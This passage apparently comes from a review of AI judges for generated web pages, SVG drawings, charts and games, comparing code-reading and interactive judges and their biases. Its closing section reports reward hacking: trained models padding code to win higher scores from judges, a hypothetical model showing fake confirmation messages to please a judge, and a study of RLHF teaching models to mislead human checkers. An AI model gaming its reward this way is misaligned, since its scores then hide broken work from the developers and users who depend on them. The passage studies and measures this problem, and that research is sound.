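Part of the problem was the rubrics, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from the users' requests. When a request was general, Gemini sometimes added details that nobody had asked for. In another example, the request left the rating categories open, but the rubric named specific ones. GPT-4.1 accepted the page's own category, "Organization", as equivalent, while DeepSeek-R1 rejected it.

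Li and colleagues show that this error occurs but don't count how often. It favours pages whose labels happen to match the rubric, much as Liu and Tatar's comparison of Unity games favoured games that used the same names as the originals.

### Approving code that doesn't work

Judges that only read code can also be too generous. In a separate test, Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write small tasks for generated web pages, such as clicking a tab or editing text. They tried all 502 tasks by hand and found that 279 were possible and 223 were impossible. GPT-4.1 then read the code and predicted which tasks would work.

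It correctly approved 90.0% of the tasks that worked, but only 72.1% of all its approvals were correct. These figures imply about 251 correct approvals and 97 false ones, so it approved about 44% of the tasks that didn't work. For DeepSeek-V3, the same calculation gives 51%. (A judge that operated the pages made fewer false approvals but rejected more tasks that worked.)

In one of the impossible tasks, a page for reviewing questions displays each question in a text field, but the user can't edit it. A single line of React code can cause a fault like this:

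```
<input value={question} />
```

The line creates a text field containing the question, but the user can't edit it because React restores the stored text after every keystroke unless the code also handles typing. A judge that looks for code related to editing will find this line, but to notice the fault, it has to work out what happens after a keystroke. Elements that were present but didn't work accounted for 35.9% of the impossible tasks, and missing elements accounted for another 30.9%.

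### Scores for drawings

Judges make different errors on still drawings, which have no hidden behaviour. In *VectorGym*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven model judges and 17 people rate SVG drawings from 0 to 5. Both groups got the same instructions, which were to focus on the main objects and their number, colours and positions, and to ignore small differences in style. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had made the drawings from rough sketches, requests to edit an existing drawing, or text alone.

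The paper measures the correlation between each judge's ratings and people's. It averages this over the three generators and the original drawings made by people. The originals distort the average. In the sketch and editing tasks, the judge compares a drawing with the original, so an original is compared with itself and the selected judges always gave it a 5. A constant score has no defined correlation with anything, but the paper enters it as 1.00. The last column leaves the originals out:

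| Task | Best judge | Published average | Average for generated drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing from a sketch | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Editing a drawing | GPT-5.1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Drawing from text | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Judging a drawing made from text is still the hardest task, but the gap is much smaller than in the published averages. Having a picture to compare with probably makes the sketch task easier.

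For drawings made from text, the judges were also too generous. These are the average ratings:

| Who made the drawing | People | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.19 | 3.40 | 3.52 | 3.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.73 | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.33 | 4.55 | 4.24 | 4.10 |
| A person (the original) | 4.66 | 4.87 | 4.56 | 4.18 |

People rated the originals 1.33 points higher than the best model's drawings. The gap shrinks to 0.32 with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and almost disappears with Claude. Anyone relying on these judges would conclude, contrary to the human ratings, that models draw nearly as well as people.

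The correlations are lower than the 0.79 for the rubric-based judge in *RULER*, probably in part because Rodriguez and colleagues calculated them separately for each generator, so a judge's ability to tell better generators from worse ones did not raise them. Among pairs that neither people nor the judge rated equal, the RULER judge put about 88% in the same order as people did, compared with about 77% for the aesthetic score and 76% for CLIP.

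Narrow questions are easier for model judges than overall grades. In *SVGEval*, 12 general models answered yes-or-no questions such as whether two openings on an object are at different heights. They were right 69% to 89% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. When they graded drawings from 1 to 5, they were off by an average of 0.71 to 1.36 points. Their errors were larger for layout and geometry, such as spacing and closed outlines, than for style or how well the drawing matched the request.

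The paper also reports that the models came within one point of the human grade in only 42% to 67% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with their average errors. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 66.6% of cases, so the other 33.4% of its grades would be off by at least two points. Those grades alone would produce an average error of at least 0.67. Its reported average is 0.71, so at most about 4% of its grades could be off by exactly one point. That is very unlikely on a five-point scale, so one of the two measures probably doesn't match its definition.

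### Missed faults in charts

Charts combine the problems of code and pictures, and a small mistake can change what the data seem to show. Wu and colleagues asked judges to accept or reject 650 generated charts, about half of which experts had found acceptable. Some charts were copies of a reference chart, and others were edits that had to make the requested change and leave everything else alone.

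| Judge | Good copies accepted | Bad copies accepted | Good edits accepted | Bad edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.6% | 42.1% | 95.1% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.7% | 16.3% | 90.7% | 30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.1% | 43.9% | 87.7% | 64.3% |

Most judges were lenient, but GPT-5.2 was strict with copies and rejected more than a third of the good ones. Many small open models accepted almost everything. LLaVA-Critic-R1, for example, accepted 98.1% of the good copies and 90.6% of the bad ones. It is a version of another model with extra training as a critic, which raised its acceptance rate for edits from 48.7% to 72.2%.

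At these rates, if 20 of 100 edited charts were wrong, Gemini 3 Pro would accept about 76 good charts and 7 bad ones, so about 9% of the accepted charts would be bad. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would accept 70 good charts and 13 bad ones, so about 15% would be bad.

Wu and colleagues describe three typical mistakes. Comparing two charts, a judge preferred the one with more explicit labels and missed its overlapping text. Another judge accepted a cluttered copy that was missing some of the data. In the editing task, a judge confirmed that the requested change was there but missed that other parts of the chart had changed too.

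Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped only a little. GPT-5.2 improved moderately on edits and Gemini 3 Pro on copies, but most open models barely improved or got slightly worse with up to nine votes. Voting removes random errors but reinforces consistent ones. If a judge gives the same verdict on a bad chart in 70% of its attempts, a majority of nine independent attempts will give that verdict about 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

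### Different reasons for liking a picture

A model judge that interprets a picture correctly may still weigh its qualities differently than people do. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) had more than 40 people compare pairs of pixel pictures overall and on six qualities, including style, anatomy and the presence of the requested objects. GPT-4o and other models answered the same questions.

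People's overall verdict was closely related to every quality except whether the requested objects were present. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall verdict was strongly related to that quality. GPT-4o's verdicts on the separate qualities were only weakly related to one another, whereas people's verdicts on anatomy and visual glitches, for example, tended to go together.

GPT-4o's overall agreement with people was low (kappa 0.176). That figure may overstate the disagreement, because the answers had five levels and ordinary kappa treats "slightly better" and "much better" as a complete mismatch. The correlation between its ratings and people's was 0.461. PickScore, a much smaller reward model, had a similar kappa (0.164) and a slightly higher correlation (0.498). When the researchers compared a subset of the human ratings with those of college students, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.7 and the correlation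 from 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the question. People therefore agreed with one another more closely than GPT-4o agreed with them.

Some of the gap comes from perception rather than taste. The researchers also made pictures of 3D human bodies, half of them with joints bent in impossible ways. People could easily spot the wrong ones, but the models were much worse at it. All the models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may detect such faults better.

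### Judging one's own drawing

A model that can judge a drawing might also be able to improve its own. In *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle* (2025), the programmer Robert Glaser asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to draw Simon Willison's pelican, look at the rendering, and keep improving the code until they judged the drawing good enough. The models stopped after three to six rounds.

The results were mixed. Claude Opus 4.1 added a chain between the pedals and the rear wheel and gave the pelican arms that reached the handlebars. GPT-5.1 at low effort added a glow to the sun but left the bicycle broken. GPT-5-Codex began with a confusing stack of pelican parts and added more layers. Most models hardly changed the composition of their first drawing. Glaser suggests that some models mistake complexity for quality. He shows one series of drawings per model and judged them himself, so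 his trials show what can happen but not how often.

Perlman, Beetham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Constrained Iterative Refinement for Scalable Vector Graphics Generation with Off-the-Shelf VLMs*, ran a controlled version with two small open models, Qwen3.5 9B and 27B. The models either drew once or saw each rendering and revised it for up to 10 or 20 rounds. Here are the results for drawings made from text, averaged over both models:

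| Method | Files that rendered | CLIP score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 83.7% | 0.255 | 4.655 |
| Rewrite the whole file each round | 47.5% | 0.246 | 4.560 |
| Add or replace pieces of code | 18.0% | 0.205 | 4.415 |
| Change shapes through fixed commands | 78.5% | 0.226 | 4.480 |

Revision made every number worse. Each round gave the model another chance to break the file, and the drawings that still rendered didn't score higher. The scores cover only those drawings, so each row describes a different set, and CLIP is a weak measure of details anyway. Revision did help when models had to copy a picture using a restricted set of SVG commands. Rewriting the file raised the similarity to the original from 0.411 to 0.617, but the first attempts were very poor. Perlman and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 but show only example pictures, so the study provides little evidence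 about the strongest models.

A second attempt can raise a model's average score by repairing programs that didn't run, even if it doesn't improve charts that had already rendered. In *MM-ReCoder* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B's average score for copying charts rose by 1.5% on the second attempt, while the share of programs that ran rose by 10.7%. For charts that rendered both times, the score fell by 1.03%. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B showed the same pattern, with a fall of 0.26%.

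The best evidence for self-correction comes from slide editing. *ACE* (2026) is a slide editor that revises slides only when a critic gives them a low score. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 35 of 53 tasks passed on the first attempt. Of the other 18, 13 improved, 2 stayed the same and 3 got worse. Returning to the earlier version whenever the critic's score dropped prevented all three declines. Some of the improvement may be luck, because a task that is revised after an unfairly low score will probably score higher next time even if the slides don't change.

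It seems to make little difference whether a model's work is criticized by the model itself or by a separate judge. In *ReDeck* (2026), which turns documents into slides, written criticism from the two sources led to results within one point of each other on every measure.

A model has to notice a fault and then find the code that causes it, and training can help with the first step. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), a model answered questions about pictures, some of which contained a deliberate error. On questions about the property that the error changed, its accuracy rose from 60.0% to 96.6% after one round of training. Programs rendered these pictures, so the model wasn't looking at its own mistakes. Perlman and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to link what looks wrong to the right line of code. *IntroSVG* (2026) trains one model both to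 draw and to criticise, using its failed drawings as examples to correct, and reports that the model can improve its own drafts over up to three rounds. The paper measures this improvement with automatic scores such as CLIP and HPS, which have the weaknesses described earlier.

### Favouring one's own work

A model that judges its own output may also rate it too highly. A preference for its own output doesn't prove bias, since that output may be better. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) separated bias from real differences in quality using 54,000 picture captions. Twelve models wrote the captions, and each model scored all of them.

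Koyama and colleagues rescaled each judge's scores to the same average and spread, so that a generous judge no longer stood out. They then rescaled the scores that each caption writer had received, which removed most of the difference in quality between writers. The resulting scores showed how much a judge liked a writer compared with the other judges. All 12 models rated their own captions higher than this comparison would predict. If each model had been equally likely to score itself above or below the prediction, all 12 would land above it only about once in 4,000 tries. The results are in standard deviations, so they don't show how many extra points a model gives itself. The researchers also found that related models tended to favour one another, and that combining several judges reduced the bias.

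Tests can provide an outside standard for checking a judge's verdicts on code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) defines a judge's bias as the average difference between its verdict (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and the test result. If a judge approves 80 of 100 programs and only 60 pass, its bias is +0.20. A higher bias for the judge's own programs than for those of other models would suggest favouritism. A judge with zero bias can still give wrong verdicts, because false approvals and false rejections can cancel out.

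Drawings have no such tests, but the human ratings in *VectorGym* can take their place. For drawings made from text, people rated Gemini 3 Pro's 0.60 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5's. All three model judges rated Claude's drawings higher relative to Gemini's than people did. Gemini put its own drawings only 0.19 points ahead, Claude rated the two sets almost equally, and GPT-5.1, which had made neither set, put Claude's 0.09 points ahead. A preference shared by all three judges therefore explains Claude's ratings better than self-preference does. These averages cover only about 100 requests, so they could easily hide a small self-preference.

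## Model judges that operate the application

Judges that read code often approve functions that don't work, because they have to predict what a click will do. A computer-use agent, which is a model that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, can click and look at the result. Chi and colleagues call judging with such agents Interaction-as-a-Judge, and they tested it on web pages and games from Code Arena.

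### From clicks to a verdict

The agent receives the user's request and a screenshot of the application, then chooses an action, such as clicking, dragging, pressing keys or waiting. A program carries out the action in a browser and returns a new screenshot, which the agent uses to choose its next action. In the main experiments on users' votes, the agent takes at most 30 steps per application and stops earlier if it decides that it has tried everything. The actions and the resulting screens make up the interaction trace.

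For the web shop with the false discount message, part of a trace might look like this:

| Action | Screen afterwards |
|---|---|
| Click "Add to basket" | Total: $100 |
| Click the field for promotional codes | The cursor is in the field |
| Type SAVE20 and press Enter | "Discount applied!" Total: $100 |

A judge will find the fault without reading any code if it compares the two totals, but it will approve the faulty function if it only looks for a confirmation message. The trace provides better evidence, but the judge still has to interpret it.

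To predict which of two pages a user preferred, the agent explores each page separately, and a judge then compares the evidence from both. To check a list of requirements, a single agent both explores and judges. *Cookie-Bench* (2026), a test of generated websites, has its agent finish exploring before any scoring starts, so that an early verdict doesn't influence how the agent interprets what it finds later.

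A model may take several seconds to choose an action in a game, and by then the player's character could be dead. Chi and colleagues therefore pause the game while the model chooses, then let it run for up to half a second per action.

Thirty actions thus allow at most about 15 seconds of play. The users whose votes the judge has to predict spent a median of 188 seconds before voting, so they could reach parts of a game that the agent never saw. Half a second is also long enough for the agent to miss events in a fast game. At 60 frames per second, the player in the earlier platform example would fall past the platform in a tenth of a second, and the agent's next screenshot would show only that the player was gone.

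The available actions also limit what the agent can find. It has no command to reload the page, so it would have trouble finding a fault like the one in the image galleries, where the wrong pictures became favourites after a reload.

### Choosing the next action

Chi and colleagues compared three ways of choosing actions:

| Method | How it works | Model calls to choose the actions | What it is likely to miss |
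|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | A model sees the screen after each action and chooses the next one | Up to 30 per application | Features it has no steps left to try |
| Planned once | A model reads the code, sees the first screen and writes the whole list of actions | 1 | Anything that requires a reaction to an unexpected screen |
| Random | A program picks among the visible controls | None | Functions that need sensible input or several actions in the right order |

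The random method looks for buttons, links and text fields on the screen and picks one at random. If it picks a text field, it types a phrase from a fixed list. On a page with 20 controls, 30 random clicks have about a 79% chance of hitting any particular one. But the chance of making three particular clicks in the right order is only about 19%, even if the other clicks don't interfere. Many games have no buttons, so the method picks keys and screen positions at random instead.

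A plan made in advance can combine actions sensibly, but it can't adapt to their results. If a click was supposed to open a window and didn't, the next clicks in the plan will land on whatever is there instead.

To compare the methods, the researchers trained small models to predict users' votes from traces, without seeing any code. The models agreed with 67.95% of votes when the traces came from random actions, 69.03% when they came from a single plan and 70.07% when they came from step-by-step actions. Each figure comes from one trained model, so the exact differences are uncertain. The method mattered more for games, where switching a trained model from random to step-by-step traces, without retraining it, raised its agreement by 2.4 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the model.

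### Planning every action in advance

The step-by-step method gave the best results, but it is also the most expensive. Chi and colleagues describe cost as one of the biggest obstacles and mostly used a cheaper model, GPT 5.6 Luna, as their agent. The Qwen Team chose to plan once because it needs a judge that can score huge numbers of pages during training. *The Verification Horizon* also cites the risk that an agent deciding one action at a time will build on its own mistakes.

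The Qwen Team's judge works in four steps:

1. A program loads the page and collects its elements, the state of the browser and the keys the page responds to. The system also writes a checklist of critical points and details.
2. A planner writes the complete list of actions, using a fixed set of operations such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form.
3. A browser carries out the list and records the screen, changes in the page's structure and any error messages.
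4. A judge receives sampled frames from the recording, the source code and the checklist, and gives a score.

The Qwen Team tested how stable the scores are by repeating different parts of the process on 300 tasks and converting the results to leaderboard-style ratings. Over five runs, the ratings had standard deviations of 3 to 11 points, and the largest difference between two runs was 30 points. On the usual scale, a 30-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons.

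The results don't reliably show which step adds the most noise. For an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Max, repeating every step, including writing the page, produced a standard deviation of 2.8 points, while repeating only the last step produced 11.4. A full repeat includes the noise of the last step, so it should vary at least as much. Five runs are probably too few to measure these differences.

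Giving the planner the checklist raised the ratings of both tested models by about 15 points, perhaps because the planner then tried more of the features that counted toward the rating. So a comparison between two models is fair only if the judge plans its actions the same way for both. A judge that gives consistent ratings can still be inaccurate, because it could miss the same fault every time.

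### An agent that did no better than plain judges

An earlier agent, which Li and colleagues built in 2025 to judge pairs of pages from WebDev Arena, gave disappointing results. It used the rubric for each request as its plan, and UI-TARS-1.5, a model made for operating screens, tried out the rubric's items in up to 5 steps for a simple interaction and up to 15 for a complex one. The page with the higher rubric score won.

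The agent graded pages one at a time and agreed with experts on 60.55% of the pairs. Of the 17 plain judges that also graded pages one at a time, on the five-point scale, only two did better. The best plain judge agreed with experts on 70.3% of the pairs, but it saw both pages together.

The fairest comparison is with plain judges that used the same rubrics and also graded one page at a time. Without ties, each of the eight agreed with the experts in 73% to 75% of cases, while the agent agreed in 70.8%. So operating the pages gave slightly worse results than reading their code.

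The 502 separate tasks that Li and colleagues had tried by hand help explain why. The agent had a precision of 82.4%, meaning that this share of the tasks it approved really worked. Its recall was 70.3%, the share of working tasks that it approved. GPT-4.1, reading only code, had reached 72.1% and 90.0%. In numbers of tasks, that means:

| Judge | Working, approved | Working, rejected | Broken, approved | Broken, rejected |
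|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 196 | 83 | 42 | 181 |
| GPT-4.1 reading code | 251 | 28 | 97 | 126 |

GPT-4.1 and the agent each judged 377 tasks correctly (75.1%), but they made different mistakes. GPT-4.1 approved code that looked as if it should work. The agent often failed to carry out a task and attributed the failure to the page. In one case, it reported that a task was impossible because it couldn't find a "regenerate" button that was visible in its screenshot. It was also as literal as the plain judges and rejected the row of stars labelled "Presentation".

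The agent's false alarms are especially harmful when most functions work. At these rates, if 90 of 100 functions work, the agent would report about 35 faults, 27 of them false alarms. GPT-4.1 would report about 15, including 9 false alarms, but would miss 4 of the 10 real faults, compared with 2 for the agent.

False alarms also make it harder to rank two similar pages. Suppose one page has ten working functions and the other has nine working and one broken. If each judge counts the functions it approves and its mistakes are independent, the results would be:

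| Judge | Prefers the better page | Tie | Prefers the worse page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 50% | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 reading code | 49% | 27% | 23% |

Both judges choose the better page about half the time, but the agent more often ranks the worse page higher because it randomly rejects many working functions.

Li and colleagues also combined the two approaches. Plain judges assessed the purpose and appearance of each page, and a behaviour passed if either the plain judge or the agent approved it. This raised agreement by only 1.2 or 1.3 points, depending on the plain judge. Under this rule, the agent can correct a plain judge that rejects a working function but not one that approves a broken function, even though the agent is best at detecting broken functions.

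Li and colleagues based their agent on the one in *You Don't Know Until You Click* (2025), which had better results. That paper reports a correlation of 0.85 between its agent's assessments and people's on individual features, compared with 0.58 for a general browsing agent. Its agent took nine minutes per application, while the general agent took thirteen and a half. These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' because an agent can be good at telling whether a feature works and still have trouble ranking two pages of similar quality.

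### Predicting which page users prefer

The 2026 results are more encouraging. Chi and colleagues tested judges on the 6,858 pairs of applications described earlier. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with 65.6% of the votes without interaction and 69.1% when it also received step-by-step traces. The gain of about 240 pairs is too large to attribute to chance.

Experts matched only 77.4% of the votes on WebDev Arena, excluding ties. If that is also about the most a judge could match here, the traces closed roughly 30% of the gap between Gemini and the experts.

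Traces didn't help every judge. GPT 5.6 Luna did about as well with code alone. It was already good at judging from code, and adding even one screenshot made it worse, so the researchers suspect that it can't use images properly.

In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they asked GPT-4o which of two web-browsing agents had done a task better. GPT-4o agreed with people 79% of the time when it read a written record of the agents' actions, but only 68% when it also saw animations of their screens. With 25 tasks, the difference is about three verdicts, so this is weak evidence on its own.

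Chi and colleagues also trained a reward model on about 20,000 earlier votes, starting from the small model Qwen3.5-9B. With step-by-step traces, it agreed with 70.2% of the test votes according to the paper's introduction and 70.8% according to its results section. No table gives the main result, so it's unclear which figure is right. Either way, the reward model did only slightly better than Gemini, which had no special training for the task.

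A version that received traces but no code reached 69.0%, compared with 69.7% for one that received only code. The version without code is useful for judging applications whose code isn't available.

To find out which part of a trace helps, the researchers trained more judges on games alone:

| What the judge received | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| Code | 68.6% |
| Code and a written record of the agent's actions and reasons | 68.7% |
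| Code and frames from the recording | 70.2% |
| Code, frames and the written record | 70.2% |

The gain came from seeing the game, since the written record made no difference. Much of it came from the first few frames. In a related test without code, agreement was 64.4% with only the first frame, 67.8% with the first four and 69.3% with all 26. By the paper's timing, the first four frames cover less than a second of recording.

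A judge can therefore predict many votes from how a game starts and moves, before testing much of the game. Predicting those votes is weak evidence that the judge would find a fault that appears later. Judges also got no credit for noticing the most obvious failures, because the filtering had removed them.

Interaction helped most with simulations, where the average gain over judging from code and a screenshot was 2.8 points, and games, where it was 1.7 points. Across four judges and seven kinds of application, interaction produced a statistically significant improvement in 14 of 28 comparisons, a decline in one and no clear difference in the rest.

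### Checking requirements in games

Votes don't show whether a particular function works, so Chi and colleagues built a second test from the game projects described earlier. It covers 222 versions of the games and combines the 323 broken requirements drawn from users' complaints with 89 working ones, taken from repaired versions in which users had confirmed that a fault was gone.

The agent could read the code and play the game, and it had to mark each listed requirement as working, broken or impossible to verify. A code-only agent did the same without playing. With GPT 5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, the results were:

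| Judge | Broken requirements identified | Working requirements identified | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 63.0% | 91.0% | 77.0% |
| Code and play | 71.1% | 92.1% | 81.6% |

The main improvement the paper reports, from 77.0% to 81.6%, is in the last column's average, which gives broken and working requirements equal weight. Accuracy across all 412 requirements would be lower, about 69% without play and 76% with it, because broken requirements were more common and harder to identify.

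Playing the games thus revealed about 26 more of the 323 faults without causing more false alarms. Better models also found more. GPT 5.6 Luna identified 65.2% of the broken requirements when it could play, Terra 68.0% and Sol 71.1%. But even Sol failed to identify 29% of faults that a user had noticed and that the list described. (Some of these may be cases that it marked as impossible to verify.)

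The agents had more trouble finding the broken requirements without a list, whether or not they played the game. A list specifies where to look and what should happen there. Without one, an agent has to reach the right part of the game, trigger the fault and recognise that the result isn't what the user wanted. The last step can be impossible if the feature wasn't in the user's request.

*GUITAR-Bench* (2026) planted faults in 20 applications and measured separately how many an agent reached and how many of those it recognised. Two human reviewers who followed written instructions for triggering each fault agreed on 85% of them, and a third person settled the rest.

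Other tests of judges that operate applications report results that look better. In *Vision2Web* (2026), a test of website building, the judge's verdicts matched human labels in 218 of 250 checks (87.2%). But if 87% of the functions worked, a judge that approved everything would score about the same.

The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) warns about this problem. It describes a test of 100 generated games in which programs that checked the games' behaviour directly scored 92.6%, while a model judge that watched video scored 78.4%. The scores are balanced accuracy, the same kind of average as in the last column above. A program is still the better judge when someone can write an exact rule for the behaviour.

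Agents seem more reliable for comparing models than for grading a single game. *GameAnything* (2026) combined replays of games with independent playtesting by agents. Across 40 games by six models, its scores ranked the models in the same order as people did, but its scores for individual games differed from people's by an average of 8.8 points out of 100.

### Why the results changed between 2025 and 2026

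The two studies of web applications seem to disagree about whether operating them helps, but part of the difference comes from how they report their results. The same average of working and broken cases can be calculated for the 502 tasks from 2025:

| Study and judge | Working cases identified | Broken cases identified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, code only | 90.0% | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| 2025, operating the page | 70.3% | 81.2% | 75.7% |
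| 2026, code only | 91.0% | 63.0% | 77.0% |
| 2026, code and play | 92.1% | 71.1% | 81.6% |

By this measure, operating the application already helped slightly in 2025. The 2025 and 2026 results aren't directly comparable, because one study used small tasks on web pages and the other used real complaints about games. But the 2025 agent's better detection of faults came with many false alarms, while the 2026 agent's didn't.

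One likely reason is that the 2026 agent could also read the code. If it couldn't find a button on the screen, it could check whether the button existed. The 2025 agent could see only the screen, and each of its failed attempts counted against the page.

The designs also differ in how they predict preferences. Li and colleagues reduced each page to a weighted share of passed items and compared the two totals. Chi and colleagues gave the judge the recordings and code of both pages. A judge that sees the recording may notice that the agent missed a button, but a program that counts passes and failures can't. The 2025 agent also couldn't compare pages side by side, which had helped the plain judges.

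The two studies also used different labels. Li and colleagues used experts' verdicts and included ties, while Chi and colleagues used users' votes and left ties out. Comparing the studies' agreement rates therefore can't show how much agents have improved.

Chi and colleagues tested more directly whether the quality of the agent matters. They took judges trained on recordings by GPT 5.4 Mini and gave them recordings of the same games by a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-27B. The judges' agreement with users fell by about 3 points. For the 9B judge, it fell from 70.2% to 67.4%, below the 68.6% of a judge that saw only code. Some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar style of the new recordings, but the test still shows that a judge can do worse with recordings of poor interaction than with no recordings.

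Neither study isolates the effect of each difference. A useful experiment would have a current agent judge the 2025 pages twice, once with the old pass-or-fail method and once with recordings and code side by side.

### Repairing a game by playing it

A judge that finds a fault can also help a model fix it. Chi and colleagues gave GPT 5.6 Luna the games with broken requirements and asked it to repair them. It had five rounds to change the code and check the result. In one version of the experiment, it could check by playing the game, and in the other it could only read the code.

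After five rounds, the model had repaired 75.5% of the broken requirements when it could play and 55.4% when it couldn't. Its repair rate was already higher with play after the first round. Playing also made its reports on its own work more accurate, judged against the verdicts of a stronger model, GPT 5.6 Sol. A model that wrongly believes a repair has worked has little reason to try again, so better checking probably explains much of the difference.

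Sol, not people, judged these success rates. If Sol made mistakes on repaired games at the same rate as in the requirements test, and accepted every broken requirement that it failed to identify, the true rates would be about 74% with play and 42% without. The gap would be larger than reported because random mistakes make two groups look more alike.

But Sol's mistakes may not be random, because Sol and Luna belong to the same model family and may overlook the same faults. Luna kept changing a game until it looked right during play, and Sol then judged the game by playing it, so any shared oversights would favour the repairs that Luna had checked by playing. The researchers partly addressed this by having Sol grade the games again from code alone, and the version with play still did better. Having people test even a sample of the repaired games would give stronger evidence.

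The comparison also gave both versions the same number of rounds, but playing a game takes extra model calls. The experiment therefore doesn't show which method repairs more faults for the same money.

*GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026) separates repair from grading more strictly. One agent plays each game and lists fixes for the model that wrote it. This agent doesn't see the rubric used for the final score, so the model can't simply work through the rubric's items. A separate judge then plays the finished game and grades it by the rubric, which people wrote. The model could still benefit from any blind spots that the agent and the judge share. The researchers also compared the judge's verdicts on all 200 games in the benchmark with those of people who hadn't seen the judge's verdicts.

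## What happens when a model is trained on an imperfect judge

During training, a judge's mistakes can make a model's pages worse, whereas mistakes in ranking finished pages leave those pages unchanged. Developers use the judge's scores to decide which of the model's attempts it should learn from, so a habit that earns undeserved points will become more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when the training score goes up but the quality it was meant to measure doesn't.

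### A small preference and many rounds

Suppose a judge grades web pages on a scale of about 100 points. Its scores reflect quality perfectly, except that it adds one point for every 100 lines of code. In each round, a model writes eight pages for one request, and training then makes it more likely to write pages like the highest-scoring one.

In an early round, the eight pages differ a lot in quality, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Their lengths have a standard deviation of 100 lines, which is worth only 1 point, so the winner is usually a good page. Many rounds later, the model has stopped making the mistakes it can easily avoid. The standard deviation of quality has shrunk to 0.5 points, but the lengths vary as much as before. If quality and length follow independent bell curves, the results are:

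| | Early round | Late round |
|---|---|---|
| How much better the winner is than the average page | 7.0 points | 0.3 points |
| How much longer the winner is | 28 lines | 127 lines |
| How often the judge prefers the better of two pages | 94% | 65% |

If the model learns fully from each winner, ten late rounds will add almost 1,300 lines of code and raise the score by 16 points, only 3 of which reflect better pages. The judge is the same throughout. A developer who tested it on early pages would find that it agreed with the truth 94% of the time and could easily miss the problem.

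Extra code can also do harm. If every 100 lines lowered quality by half a point, for instance by adding bugs, the judge's score would still rise by half a point on balance, so training would make the pages longer and worse.

### Training on judges of web pages

The Qwen Team trained a model to write web pages through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *The Verification Horizon* reports that judges given only source code and screenshots were easy to exploit. The model raised its score by writing more and more CSS, which controls a page's appearance, and JavaScript, which controls its behaviour. When the judge was also given recordings of the page in use, the length of the code stayed stable and the test scores ended up higher.

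The Qwen Team's explanation is that this judge bases its score on what the page does. But the judge also reads the code, so it could still have some preference for length. The recordings may simply give it better evidence, so that any such preference affects its score less.

In a second experiment, an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Plus wrote four pages for each request, and the Qwen Team trained it on the page that the interactive judge rated highest. The model's score on an internal test with human graders rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an automatic internal benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545. The human grades suggest that the judge picks pages people like. However, the paper compares the trained model only with the version before this training. Training that version on a random page from each set of four would show how much of the gain came from the judge's choices.

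Chi and colleagues compared two kinds of reward more directly. They started from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and trained one copy with a reward model that saw only code and another with one that saw only recordings of the page in use. To save money, a program made these recordings by choosing actions at random. Both copies also lost points for pages that failed to build or render. On 600 test requests, the results were:

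| Reward based on | Pages that built successfully | Amount of code |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 81.3% | |
| Interaction only | 88.5% | 35.7% less |

(The paper's introduction applies the 35.7% to the growth of the code during training, which would be a smaller difference.)

Shorter code may explain most of the improvement in builds. If every line is equally likely to break a page, cutting 35.7% of the lines would raise the success rate from 81.3% to about 87.5%. So the interaction reward may have helped mainly because it gave the model no reason to write unnecessary code.

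Each reward model gave the higher score to the copy trained on it, as expected, so those scores can't show which copy writes better pages. Chi and colleagues therefore used a separate internal judge that Arena had calibrated to its leaderboard. Among pages that built and rendered, the copy trained with the interaction reward had a win rate 6.7 percentage points higher than the original model's. The paper describes its quality as comparable to that of the copy trained on code, so its clearest advantages over that copy are that it writes less code and has fewer failed builds.

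The two teams' results are consistent but limited. One team trained a small model, the other trained its own models, and both relied partly on internal graders. Chi and colleagues also left games out of the training because choosing actions at random is rarely a good way to play. Games were among the applications where interaction had helped judges most, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works where it would be most useful.

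A judge that scores recordings could also have weaknesses. For example, a model might learn that showing a message such as "Discount applied!" after a click raises its score, whether or not the price changes. Measuring code length wouldn't reveal this. Researchers would have to test pages generated before and after training and count how many functions only appeared to work.

### Training on human approval

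People also miss many errors in generated code even when nobody has trained the model to win their approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes errors harder to find. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a model on people's judgements.

For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people check programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers gave a program the full reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63). The program's actual correctness correlated with the verdicts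 at only 0.49.

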